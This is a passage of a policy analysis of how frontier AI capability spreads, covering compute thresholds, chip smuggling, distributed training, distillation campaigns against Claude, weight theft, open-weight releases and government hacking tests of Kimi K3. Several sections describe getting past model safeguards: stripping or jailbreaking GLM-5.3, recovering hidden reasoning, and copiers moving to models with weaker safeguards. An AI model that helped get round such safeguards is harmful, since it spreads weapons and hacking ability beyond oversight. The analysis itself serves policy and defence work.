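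*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, an MIT study by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), found evidence that some algorithmic improvements save more compute at larger scale. The researchers trained small models and removed one improvement at a time to measure how much compute each had saved. Together with others from the literature, these improvements reduced compute needs less than 100-fold at small scale, compared with an estimated 22,000-fold for the whole field between 2012 and 2023. The researchers then compared the LSTM with the transformer at several sizes. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach a low target score and 29 times less to reach a harder one. When they projected this trend to 2023 compute levels, the move to transformers and the corrected balance between model size and data explained 88 percent (on a logarithmic scale) of the gains they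 could account for.

If that is right, much of the measured progress is available only to developers who train at large scale, and a hobbyist gains far less than the headline rate suggests. Epoch AI finds the argument persuasive but notes that the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, while the projection runs to 10^23. The study also did not test the gains from better data, which a small project might well be able to use. The scale effect probably protects governments better against individuals than against second-rank companies, which already train well above the sizes in question.

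### How long a shortage of compute keeps a project out

Suppose a capability first took C FLOP to reach, and the need falls by a factor of g every year. After t years it takes C/gᵗ. A project that can spend B FLOP gets there when C/gᵗ equals B, so the wait is

t = ln(C/B) / ln(g)

If a model first needed 10^27 FLOP to train, a project with 10^25 FLOP would have a hundredth of the required compute. It would reach the same capability after 4.2 years if that gap shrank threefold a year (g = 3), after 2.0 years at g = 10 and after 1.1 years at g = 60. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, was the first model known to have been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A project could perform 10^25 FLOP in about two months with 5,000 chips that each sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, roughly the rate of Nvidia's H100 in real training.

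| Project's compute (FLOP) | Wait at g = 3 | Wait at g = 10 | Wait at g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 4.2 years | 2.0 years | 1.1 years |
| 10^24 | 6.3 years | 3.0 years | 1.7 years |
| 10^23 | 8.4 years | 4.0 years | 2.2 years |

For the smaller budgets, the difference between g = 3 and g = 60 affects the time needed more than a hundredfold difference in compute does. A project with 10^23 FLOP under the fast estimate (g = 60) reaches the target in about half the time that a project with 10^25 FLOP needs under the slow one (g = 3).

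The formula holds the project's compute fixed. A project with a fixed budget would wait slightly less time, because chips also get cheaper. If calculations per dollar double every two years, the three waits in the first row shorten to 3.2, 1.7 and 1.0 years.

Other requirements lengthen the wait. The project needs good data, on which leading companies spend billions of dollars. It also needs engineers who can keep thousands of chips working together for months, and compute for experiments, because published results seldom include everything a newcomer needs to repeat them. Most of the compute AI developers pay for goes to experiments rather than final training runs. If our project had to use four fifths of its 10^25 FLOP for experiments, the wait at g = 10 would grow from 2.0 to 2.7 years.

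The formula also assumes that g never changes, which may be wrong if AI systems take over AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models a developer whose AI systems do a growing share of its research while its chips and human staff stay the same. Progress kept accelerating by itself in 49 percent of the simulated cases. The outcome depended most on how fast efficiency improves, and Tadepalli finds that existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. In the accelerating cases, g would rise every year, and every wait in the table would be an overestimate for a project that could learn the new methods.

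Faster rates would also overwhelm the inspectors in Scher and colleagues' agreement, who have to watch smaller sites each year. If they started with sites of 10,000 chips, three years later they would have to watch every site with about 370 chips or more at g = 3, and 10 or more at g = 10. At g = 60 they would have to watch every chip. Barnett therefore thinks that governments would also have to restrict some AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months.

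### The cost of running a model

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), published by Epoch AI in September 2026, estimates that the cost of getting a given score on a benchmark has fallen about 13-fold a year. This is not a fourth value for g, though it looks like one. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026) gives an example. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later a newer OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

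Running cost is the cost of running a finished model on the test questions, excluding training. It can fall while training cost rises, because a developer may train a small model for longer than usual to make it cheap to run. It also falls when chips get cheaper or companies cut prices to compete. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that running costs fall 5-fold to 10-fold a year. For open-weight models, it estimates that better methods account for about a threefold yearly fall, after allowing for cheaper chips.

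The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns against treating that threefold figure as confirmation of the threefold figure from Ho and colleagues. The post argues that Ho and colleagues' figure concerns training models while the other concerns running them, and that running costs have fallen mostly because developers distil their big models into small ones.

Lower running costs let anyone who has a model do more with it, though they do not increase the number of actors who can build one. Someone with a stolen model could run 13 times as many copies of an equally capable successor a year later on the same budget.

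### The frontier moves as well

Better methods also help the leading developers. Pilz and colleagues, adapting earlier work on data by Tucker and colleagues, distinguish an access effect, where a given capability needs less investment each year, from a performance effect, where a given investment buys more capability each year. In their example, a large investor is the first to build a model with some new capability. After further progress a smaller company can build one too, and eventually so can an individual, but by then the large investor has built a much stronger model.

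As the window for preemptive action against one capability closes, another opens at the frontier. This is the main objection to the claim that preemption will stop being possible, because it implies that the strongest systems will always belong to a few actors with enormous, visible sites.

In practice the leaders pull further ahead. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute behind the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and on that trend would be about 3,000 times today's by 2030. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the growth at fourfold a year over the past decade, and estimates that hardware, spending and better methods together multiply the leaders' effective compute by about ten every year. The project with 10^25 FLOP and g = 10 reaches the capability after two years. By then, a leader who began at 10^27 FLOP and grew fivefold a year is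 using 2.5 × 10^28 FLOP, with methods a hundred times better, and the gap in compute between the two has grown from a factor of 100 to a factor of 2,500.

Some AI capabilities are dangerous however strong everyone else's systems are. A model that could guide an amateur through making a new pathogen would be just as dangerous if another company had a far better one, and so would a system that escapes its owner's control and can do great damage. Harms like these have an absolute danger threshold, and the window for preemptive action closes when enough actors can cross it. The leading developers' better models help only if they can be turned into a defence, and Pilz and colleagues doubt that this always works. Even a very capable model for predicting how proteins behave may not easily find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker model designed.

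Some dangerous capabilities may also require too little computing power for a compute-based window to open. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took around the same time. A similar specialised tool that helped someone design a weapon would not need a data centre large enough to identify by satellite.

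Other harms depend on the gap between rivals' AI capabilities. A state that fears a rival's military dominance cares how far ahead that rival is, and loses little when a third country reaches the level the leaders had a year earlier. In computer security, a defender with a stronger model can find and repair weaknesses before attackers with weaker models discover them, as long as people install the repairs. For harms of this kind, which Hendrycks and colleagues mostly fear, the danger still comes from the leading projects, and they remain the targets for preemption.

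The gap between leaders and followers can also close. Pilz and colleagues point out that some tasks have a ceiling beyond which a better model is no more useful. Programs could already read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and the leaders have gained little since. If an offensive skill has such a ceiling, followers eventually match the leaders. Whether they can then do serious harm depends on whether attack or defence is easier.

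A government that worries about absolute thresholds therefore gets a new but brief chance to act with each new capability. At g = 10, it has about two years before projects with a hundredth of the leader's compute can reach the same capability. Pilz and colleagues warn that developers may discover a danger only after many people have access to the model, which would shorten that time.

### Labs with a tenth of the compute

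One way to test whether compute determines a developer's progress is to look at existing labs that have much less of it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines developers with about a tenth of a leader's compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. Epoch AI asks whether such labs can make up the difference by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the leaders' outputs.

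Lagging developers have clever researchers and a strong reason to economise, but the leaders will probably invent more, because testing ideas takes compute and the leaders can pay more for talent. Early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are about twice those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. The transformer came from Google and the first reasoning models from OpenAI. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by researchers at the University of Chicago, finds that the biggest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and could not simply be scaled up from small versions.

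Followers can catch up faster by copying the leaders' methods. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, and several developers had their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, some using several times less compute. But the leaders copy too, and a follower who learns a method on the day of release still needs perhaps three months for a training run. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not eliminated their research costs.

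Training on a stronger model's outputs helps most. Epoch AI guesses that this can cut the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of skills, though it calls the evidence patchy. Overall, it judges that labs with a tenth of the leading labs' compute probably cannot keep up at the frontier.

That is good news for leading labs that want to stay ahead, but less so for a government worried about an absolute threshold. By the formula above, a tenfold shortage of compute delays a lab by about two years at g = 3 and one year at g = 10. A lab with that shortage can trail the leaders indefinitely and still pass every threshold they passed, a year or two later.

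### Where the chips are

Algorithmic progress lowers the number of chips a project needs, but governments have more control over how many it can get. Few factories make the chips, and Barnett counts only a handful of suppliers for the fast memory and the lithography machines (which print the circuits) that chipmaking needs. A simpler way of making AI chips could end this concentration, but new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. Governments would therefore find it much easier to track new chips as they leave the factory than to trace chips already sold.

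AI chips ship in such large quantities that diverting even a small share matters. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its findings, includes an estimate that Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the quarter before. One percent of that shipment would be equivalent to 20,000 H100s. Barnett's estimate of the number of chips needed to train a frontier model starts at 10,000.

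Smuggling already happens on that scale. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia, which would be about 100,000 chips at $30,000 each. Barnett also cites a March 2026 CNN report on American charges that a technology company's co-founder diverted $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. These chips went to a country that already had several capable developers, and probably to many buyers. They did more to make a coercer's count of chips inaccurate, and any later cut-off of supplies less effective, than to create new developers.

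Legal sales also spread chips. The United States cleared sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten Chinese companies in May 2026, according to a Reuters report that Barnett cites. Most AI chips are still in American data centres, but the number in smaller countries is growing fast. For a government that wants to stop every project, the number of chips elsewhere matters more than their share of the total. Even if 95 percent of the world's chips stayed in a few well-known places, the other 5 percent could be enough for a large hidden training run, and would include more chips each year as the total grows.

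China also makes its own AI chips, though Epoch AI estimates that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has only 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### Training across scattered clusters

A project with enough chips still has to make them work together. In ordinary training, the chips exchange results after every small step, which requires very fast links and is why frontier developers build very large sites. If developers could train without those links, they could spread one training run over many small buildings, none of which would stand out.

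Several groups are working on ways to train a single model across distant sites. In a family of methods called DiLoCo, which researchers at Google developed, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. The sites therefore exchange far less data and can use ordinary long-distance connections. The 2026 publications that Barnett lists include scaling laws for DiLoCo, which predict how well it works as models get bigger, and a "decoupled" version meant to keep a run going when part of the system fails. A smaller group trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, over the internet with participants who did not have to trust one another.

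At two bytes per weight, Covenant-72B takes up about 144 gigabytes, roughly a seventh of the size of the largest downloadable models. The model is an impressive result for a scattered group, but it is far from the frontier. Google's research matters more for the future because Google has the compute to test the method at scale and publishes what it learns.

Distributed training would make a dangerous project harder to find and harder to stop. A run on 50,000 chips could use a hundred sites of 500 chips, each drawing no more power than an ordinary factory. If the method tolerates the loss of a site, raids on ten of them would slow the run by about a tenth instead of stopping it.

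Spreading training across many sites does not make the project cheaper. The owner still needs 50,000 chips, so controlling the chip supply remains useful even where searching for buildings fails. Barnett suggests further countermeasures. Governments could limit the memory in any cluster they do not monitor, which would hinder methods that keep a full copy of the model at every site. They could also lower the number of chips allowed at an unmonitored site, but they would then have to inspect many more places. Internet providers could look for the regular bursts of traffic that such a run might produce, but a competent operator might disguise them, and intelligence agencies would then have to find the run.

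## Distillation and stolen weights

A project that cannot get enough chips can save compute by learning from a model someone else has already trained. Epoch AI judged that this helps lagging labs more than inventing methods or copying them does. In 2026 the practice also became a dispute between the United States and China, which brought out detailed evidence of how much lagging labs take from the leaders.

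### How distillation works

In distillation, a weaker model (the student) learns from a stronger one (the teacher). The student's developer picks a skill, such as fixing software bugs, sends the teacher thousands of tasks that require it, discards the bad replies and trains the student on the rest.

The steps a teacher model takes are often more useful for training a student than its final answers. Qi Ruifeng (2026), a Chinese AI entrepreneur, argues in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why have American models pulled ahead again?") that in a complex software task, the last few lines of code matter less than the record of how a strong model understood the program, found the fault, ran tests and changed its plan when something failed. A student trained on such records can learn steps that carry over to other tasks. American developers therefore hide or summarise their models' reasoning. Copiers try to recover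 it, for instance by asking a model to write out how it might have reached an answer it has already given.

A small amount of data can be useful. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. They paid for each answer once and could then reuse it freely.

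Distillation works better if the student attempts each problem first and the teacher then corrects the attempt. When Alibaba tried this on its Qwen3 models, the student solved 74 percent of the problems from a mathematics competition, compared with 55 percent when it imitated finished answers. The teacher was Alibaba's own model, but a company copying a competitor's model usually sees only the text that model produces, which makes this kind of correction harder.

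The follower still needs a base model already trained on a vast amount of text, and chips to train and run the student. Reuters notes that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that labs mostly use copied data to give a model a start, and that the big gains come later from reinforcement learning. In that stage, a model attempts tasks with checkable answers and learns from its own successes and failures. According to the paper, another model's transcripts don't help there and can do harm. Microsoft AI (2026) likewise built its MAI-Thinking-1 model on the principle that capabilities should be "learned, not inherited", because it considers imitated intelligence less robust and harder to steer.

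But a strong teacher model can also help with reinforcement learning, by setting the tasks and grading the attempts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek used the company's Claude model to grade answers against a list of criteria, and that these grades served as the reward signal. So a lab can train only on its own model's attempts and still depend on a competitor's model to judge them.

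### The accusations against Chinese labs

In 2024, according to Just Security (2026), Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's paid interface. In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access in China, so the labs went through resellers that run large networks of fake accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixing the labs' requests with those of ordinary customers and replacing each account that Anthropic banned.

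In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns, now by seven Chinese labs. The table lists those for which Anthropic published counts.

| Developer | Disclosed | Exchanges with Claude | What the developer sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers |
| Moonshot AI | February | over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, computer vision |
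| MiniMax | February | over 13 million | Coding and tool use |
| Alibaba | September | over 151 million, May to July | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot AI | September | over 23 million, May to July | Reasoning |
| DeepSeek | September | over 12.1 million, 14 days in July | Reasoning |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | September | over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July | Reasoning, hacking skills |
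| Xiaomi | September | over 400,000, 20 days in March and April | Coding sessions |

The September figures total about 190 million exchanges, twelve times the February total, although some of the increase may come from better detection. The other two labs' exchanges are harder to count. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax set up a reseller behind a shell company and, Anthropic believes, harvested the conversations of the reseller's customers. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, writes that direct copying may be simple enough to stop, but the trade in third-party conversations is much harder to block.

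Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed requests from their own users to Claude without the users' knowledge, showed them Claude's replies and saved some of the exchanges for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period.

Anthropic competes with these companies and has long supported restrictions on chip sales to China, so it has reasons to make the copying look important. But it gives evidence for blaming particular labs, including internet addresses and account details that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The exchange counts are weaker evidence of how much the student models learned. For example, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean data it had already collected.

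American agencies later backed the main accusation. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six companies of systematic copying since late 2024. Their list dropped Xiaomi and SenseTime from Anthropic's seven and added StepFun. The advisory said that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million left out the cost of copied data, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). It also said that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which does not mean that Beijing ordered them.

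None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment. The three that Anthropic accused in February had not replied publicly either when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry responded to the advisory by calling the allegations groundless and describing distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use. The general point is true, and Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method, but the ministry did not address the fake accounts or the forwarded customer requests in its reply.

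### What governments have done

On 23 April, the White House responded to the first disclosures with a memorandum, NSTM-4, accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of copying American models on an industrial scale. The memorandum named no companies (Defense One, 2026). The White House promised to share intelligence with American developers, work out good defences with them, and explore ways to hold the copiers accountable.

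The memorandum also says that copied models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", though they can appear comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied the next day that this had been true a few months earlier but was no longer always true, citing the hacking skills of Zhipu's GLM 5.1. Later evidence is mixed. British testers found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 lagged far behind the frontier in hacking despite its high scores elsewhere. But Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reports Anthropic's warning that Zhipu's newer GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's strongest models, at hacking. Zhipu had run a campaign to copy hacking skills specifically before it released GLM-5.3. A copy that is worse overall may therefore still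 match the original in an ability that worries governments.

Anthropic says that an unauthorised distillation of Claude loses the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with weapons or cyberattacks. The company also reports from its own experiments that a student model can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the exchanges it learns from contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning improves performance on almost everything. Filtering out dangerous questions would therefore not be enough to keep these abilities from spreading.

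The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 43 to 0 in April to approve the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's memo *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). The bill would have the government publish a list of copiers and consider barring them from buying American technology, and would let the president freeze their assets. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) argues that leaving the freeze to the president's discretion is useful, since a lab can then avoid it if it stops copying. The bill still had to pass the full House and the Senate.

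American officials also raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. Reuters was told that the Chinese side said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete promises.

Developers can act against distillation on their own. Anthropic now looks for patterns across many accounts, shows only summaries of Claude's reasoning and can require proof of identity. The September advisory went further and suggested that developers quietly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. The Next Web objects that ordinary customers who are wrongly suspected would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

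### Homegrown and derived capability

To predict what a follower will do if the leaders cut it off, we need to know how much of its capability comes from them. Derived capability depends on a leader's outputs, and homegrown capability is what the follower could have achieved without them. The distinction is clear in principle, but nobody outside the labs can observe the model a lab would have built without copying.

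The September advisory, quoted by CyberScoop, claimed that copying campaigns "form the core" of the Chinese companies' development strategy. An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

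Followers can also copy the leaders' methods, and SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* describes this as a cycle that repeats with each major advance. These followers depend on the leaders for ideas but do not need access to the leaders' models.

ByteDance may be the closest thing to a test of whether a Chinese company can stay competitive without copying. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, barred researchers from distilling competitors' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress, according to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*. Neither Anthropic nor the American agencies named ByteDance among the copiers. If the report is right, a Chinese company can compete without copying, although ByteDance apparently expected copying to be faster.

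The public evidence is not enough to put percentages on the two parts. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure distillation's role in China's AI sector, and Qi, writing in December, thinks its contribution to each company's models cannot yet be judged accurately. A lab could settle the question by training the same model twice, once with the copied data and once without, and comparing the results. The accused labs could have done this, but they have no reason to publish the results.

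### What happens when the leaders withhold their outputs

The formula for a project's wait gives a rough idea of what is at stake. If distillation divides the compute a project needs by d, the project reaches a given capability earlier by

ln(d) / ln(g)

years, where g is the yearly fall in the compute needed. Epoch AI's guess was a several-fold saving. If d is 5, copying brings the date forward by about 18 months at g = 3, eight months at g = 10 and five months at g = 60. A follower that loses access to its teacher loses that time again. A follower that never copied loses nothing.

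This probably understates the loss, because stronger models also write much of the improved training data that makes g high. A follower's costs would fall more slowly if it had poor teachers. It could use its own earlier models or models that others publish, but these would usually be weaker than the teacher it had lost.

Qi thinks something like this is beginning. While Chinese labs could learn from American models, each improvement in those models also helped the Chinese labs keep up. Now American companies are closing off that route while using their best models to speed up their own research. Qi expects American labs to progress faster as a result, so that a steady lag becomes a growing one, but says there is not yet enough evidence to show that this has happened. Chinese models recently fell in one prominent ranking, but the ranking had changed its tests shortly before, so the drop is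 not conclusive.

A government that wants more time can deal more easily with a follower that copies other developers' models than with one that develops its own, because the copier can't start until it has access to a model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved almost half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If Anthropic had kept the model to itself for six months, MiniMax would have had to wait that long to copy it. Anthropic reports no attempts to copy Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which is open to the general public.

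Distillation also leaves traces on the servers that run the teacher model. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still under way, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. A government would have few other ways to learn so early what a foreign lab is working on. A developer building a similar model from scratch in a private data centre would leave no such record with an American company.

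But partial withholding may only send copiers elsewhere. Zhipu first tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, and gave up when the model's safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. Copiers' access to these skills therefore depends on the least protected strong model, and a government that wanted to stop the copying would have to bind every leading developer to similar rules. A developer that followed such rules alone would lose customers.

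A developer also cannot recall what has already been taken. The accused labs keep the transcripts they collected, and Just Security cites research suggesting that other Chinese labs pick up the copied abilities through published methods and open-weight models. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes borrowing in the other direction, with American developers building products on Chinese open models. A rule that treats American companies only as sources would miss some of the ways capability spreads.

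### Stolen weights

A thief who takes a model's weights gets all of its abilities without a training run or the loss of ability that comes with distillation. The theft immediately gives another party those abilities.

Stealing a model's weights does not automatically make the thief able to build such models, because the theft does not include the training data, staff or chips that produced them. But the thief can distil from the stolen model without limit, and can read the reasoning that the original developer hid from customers. Defences against distillation no longer work, because they all depend on the developer controlling access.

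The owner still has its copy after the theft and may not notice for some time. A government that counts projects by their data centres would then record one holder where there are two.

Keeping weights safe is possible but difficult against the strongest attackers. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND identified 38 ways attackers could get access to a model's weights, from bribing staff to breaking into computers. They defined five levels of security. The lowest keeps out amateurs, and the highest should withstand a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. They concluded that reaching the highest level would take much more investment over several years. Among other things, they recommend keeping copies of the weights on a small number of closely watched systems and giving fewer people access to them.

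Size gives some protection, because copying out a very large file unnoticed takes time. At one megabyte per second, a one-terabyte model would take nearly twelve days. Compression weakens that protection. Engineers often store each weight in four bits instead of sixteen so that models run on cheaper hardware, usually with a modest loss of quality. That would also cut the file to a quarter of its size and the transfer to about three days. A thief may accept a greater loss of quality than a company selling the model would, so defenders should not assume that a thief needs the full-size file.

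The likely thieves would also be hard to coerce. A state with first-rate hackers could probably retaliate, which makes using force against it risky. A criminal group may be weak but very hard to find. Either could also give copies of the weights to others.

### Coercion against a copier

If a government forces a lab to close for copying a model, that model is still on sale, and another lab can open accounts the next day. The second lab may even find the work easier, since the first lab's methods, and perhaps its transcripts, are already in circulation. The government would have to do the same to each new copier, in countries where its orders have no force.

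A government has a better chance of controlling the source model. If the model belongs to a company on its own territory, the government can use ordinary law to require identity checks, restrict access or delay a release, which immediately affects every lab that depends on the model. These measures reduce the company's sales and inconvenience its honest customers. They do little against homegrown developers, and nothing against a thief who already has the weights and can let others copy from the stolen model.

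## Open-weight releases

A developer that publishes a model's weights wants as many people as possible to have them, whereas a thief usually gains by keeping a stolen model scarce. In July 2026 Moonshot AI, one of the Chinese labs that Anthropic had accused of copying Claude, published the weights of Kimi K3, and anyone with enough disk space could download them.

### Many new holders and no new builders

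An open-weight release can give thousands of people a copy of a model in an afternoon, while cheaper training increases the number of developers over years. A one-terabyte model takes a little over two hours to download at one gigabit per second, the speed of a fast office connection. By Barnett's figures, each person then needs only a few chips to run a frontier model.

Someone who downloads a model, like someone who steals one, gets none of the chips, data or staff that produced it, so a release leaves the number of developers able to build such models almost unchanged. Force against the developer can delay its next model but does not affect the one it has already published.

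Finding and erasing most of the copies would not help much either, because any remaining copy can replace the others. If 10,000 people had downloaded a model and police around the world erased 99 percent of the copies, 100 would be left, and one of their owners could put the file back online the same evening. By contrast, when a government stops nine of ten training projects, it removes most of the danger from those projects until the owners rebuild.

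### Proving that a model is gone

Barnett calls verifiable deletion of a model "an unsolved problem". If a state trained a dangerous model, regretted it and offered to delete it in front of inspectors, watching technicians wipe one set of disks would not show that every copy was gone. During training, many copies of the weights sit on many chips, and engineers save more copies along the way. Tamper-proof records of the whole run would help, but Barnett notes that somebody might still recover the weights from physical signals that the hardware gives off, and that the developer would find this much easier than an outsider would.

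The problem therefore starts when training ends, before any release. But a government knows whom to watch while only the developer has the model. If the developer shares the weights with a few partners, Barnett thinks the authorities might be able to stop the weights from spreading further, though they would struggle to confirm that nobody had made another copy. After a public release, a government no longer knows whom to watch.

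A government that wrongly allows a dangerous release makes a much worse mistake than one that wrongly delays a harmless model, because the release cannot be undone, while a six-month delay loses only six months of whatever good the model would have done. This is a good reason to test strong models before release, but not a good reason to hold back every model, because most are too weak for a mistaken release to matter.

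### How downloaded models lose their safeguards

A company that sells access to a model can train it to refuse certain requests, run separate programs that screen questions and answers, and ban customers who misuse the service. It can't screen or ban people who download the weights and run the model themselves, and further training can undo the refusals. In a joint report with the House select committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says that people can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.3 for a few thousand dollars of computing.

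People can often bypass an open-weight model's safeguards without altering its weights. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in an Anthropic study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards switched on.

Users of a downloaded model can also share copies and run it on private machines where nobody sees what they ask, as The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* points out. Steven Adler, who used to lead dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, made the same point about biological weapons a year earlier. His *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?* (2025) warns of a freely downloadable model with expert knowledge of pathogens, on which no developer could permanently enforce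 limits.

### The official tests of Kimi K3

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026. It posted the weights on 27 July, according to *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Froman and McGuire, 2026). Between those dates, the UK and US government testing bodies, the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3's hacking skills. CAISI (2026) published the joint results on 23 July.

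One test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets in building a working attack from a known weakness in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It covers 41 such weaknesses and gives credit for each stage the model reaches. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine.

The other test is a simulated company network with about 20 computers. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, such as stealing passwords and moving between machines, before it can take the data out. The testers think a human expert would need about 20 hours.

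| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Full exploits in 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The 76 percent comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 was clearly better than Zhipu's earlier GLM-5.2, which was the strongest open-weight model at hacking in June, but clearly worse than the leading American models. K3 may have learned little about hacking from Claude, since Anthropic's filters block such requests.

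K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models managed six or seven in ten. With only ten attempts, K3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The simulated network was also easier to attack than a real one. Nobody was defending it, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had deliberately left a way through. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own if someone told it to and gave it a way in.

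For many attackers, a low success rate is good enough. The testers allowed up to 100 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, for each attempt. Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens, so an attempt that uses all of them costs around $300. If one in ten works, a successful break-in costs about $3,000, and the attacker can spread the attempts over ten companies.

K3's safeguards did not block any of these attempts. The testers published that finding four days before the weights were released, so K3 would help with hacking even before anyone could strip out its refusals. They tested the American models with safeguards switched off to measure their maximum capabilities. The public versions have safeguards, so a criminal who cannot get around them may find K3 more useful than an American model that scored twice as high.

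### Who could have stopped the release

Outside governments had eleven days to act between the announcement of K3 and the publication of its weights, and four days once the test results were out. The results gave them no strong reason to intervene, because K3 was well behind models that American companies already sold. If K3 had matched the best of those models, Britain and the United States could not have ordered Moonshot to wait, but they could have threatened sanctions or asked China to step in.

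Beijing can stop such a release and may become more willing to do so. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an emerging policy under which Chinese developers could publish basic models freely, frontier models would go through a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China. President Xi Jinping encouraged open-source AI in a speech the day after Moonshot announced K3. He also called in that speech for monitoring and emergency response systems to keep AI secure, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026).

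According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Zhipu announced on 14 August that it would hold back the weights of its next release, GLM-5.3, for two weeks of safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The resulting safeguards could not resist Fasano and colleagues' simple techniques. Zhipu was already on the American Entity List, which bars American companies from supplying it without a licence. The listing may have slowed Zhipu's work, but it did not stop the company from building or publishing the model.

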